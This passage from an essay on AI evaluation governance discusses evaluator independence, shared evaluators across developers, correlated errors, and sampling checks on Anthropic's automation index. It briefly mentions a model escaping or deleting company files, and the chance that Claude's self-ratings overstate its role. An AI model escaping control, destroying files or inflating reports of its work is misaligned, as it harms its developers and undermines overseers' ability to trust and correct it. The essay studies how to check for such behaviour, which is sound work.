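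Of these arrangements, a compulsory fee with outside control of appointments would do most to remove the evaluator's fear of losing work, provided that the law also guaranteed access. Without that guarantee, the developer could still withhold access, its strongest means of pressure, no matter who pays. The METR and Redwood investigators were cautious because they wanted companies to keep giving outsiders access, and a different source of income would not have removed that concern.

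### One evaluator for several developers

Because there are so few specialists, the same evaluator often works for competing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them and depends less on any one of them. If its confidentiality agreements allow, it can also use what it learned at one company to recognise the same problem at another.

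Developers worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Having an employee present may protect secrets, but could also make staff less willing to speak openly. A ban on simultaneous work would divide an already small supply of experts among the companies.

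The danger for the public is that one evaluator's mistake could affect the whole industry. Suppose models at four companies have the same dangerous tendency, and an evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If one evaluator uses the same flawed method at all four, there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody notices. If a different evaluator tests each company and their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is only 0.16 per cent.

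Real evaluators would fall somewhere in between, because they use similar AI tools and often know one another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum get funding from the same circle of philanthropists, who worry about AI causing a catastrophe. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Shared funders and acquaintances don't prove that anyone's findings are wrong. If they do create a bias, it might be towards alarm, whereas a developer's contractor would be tempted to play down risks. But evaluators who share a theory of what could go wrong may all neglect dangers that the theory leaves out, so it would help to include evaluators from other fields.

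### The case for in-house evaluation

A company's own evaluators know its systems better than outside evaluators do. They can watch a training run around the clock, ask a colleague what an odd log entry means, and stop the run within minutes. They can also examine customer data and model designs that even METR may not see at Anthropic, and giving more outsiders access increases the risk of a leak. The company also has good reason to want accurate results, because a model that escapes or deletes the company's files is expensive.

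The incentive is weaker when other people bear the cost, as Hugging Face did, or when an honest result would delay a profitable release. In-house evaluation is therefore best suited to finding and fixing problems, and less reliable as evidence for the public that the problems are under control. Outside evaluators can improve that evidence by checking a random sample of the internal work, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

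Anthropic's automation index would be a good place to try this. METR could pick 200 of the rated tasks at random and have people judge, without seeing Claude's verdicts, whether Claude had led each one. If Claude had led 26 per cent of all the rated tasks, the estimate would usually be within about 6 percentage points of that. This is too imprecise to distinguish 26 per cent from 30, but it would show whether Claude's verdicts greatly overstated its role.
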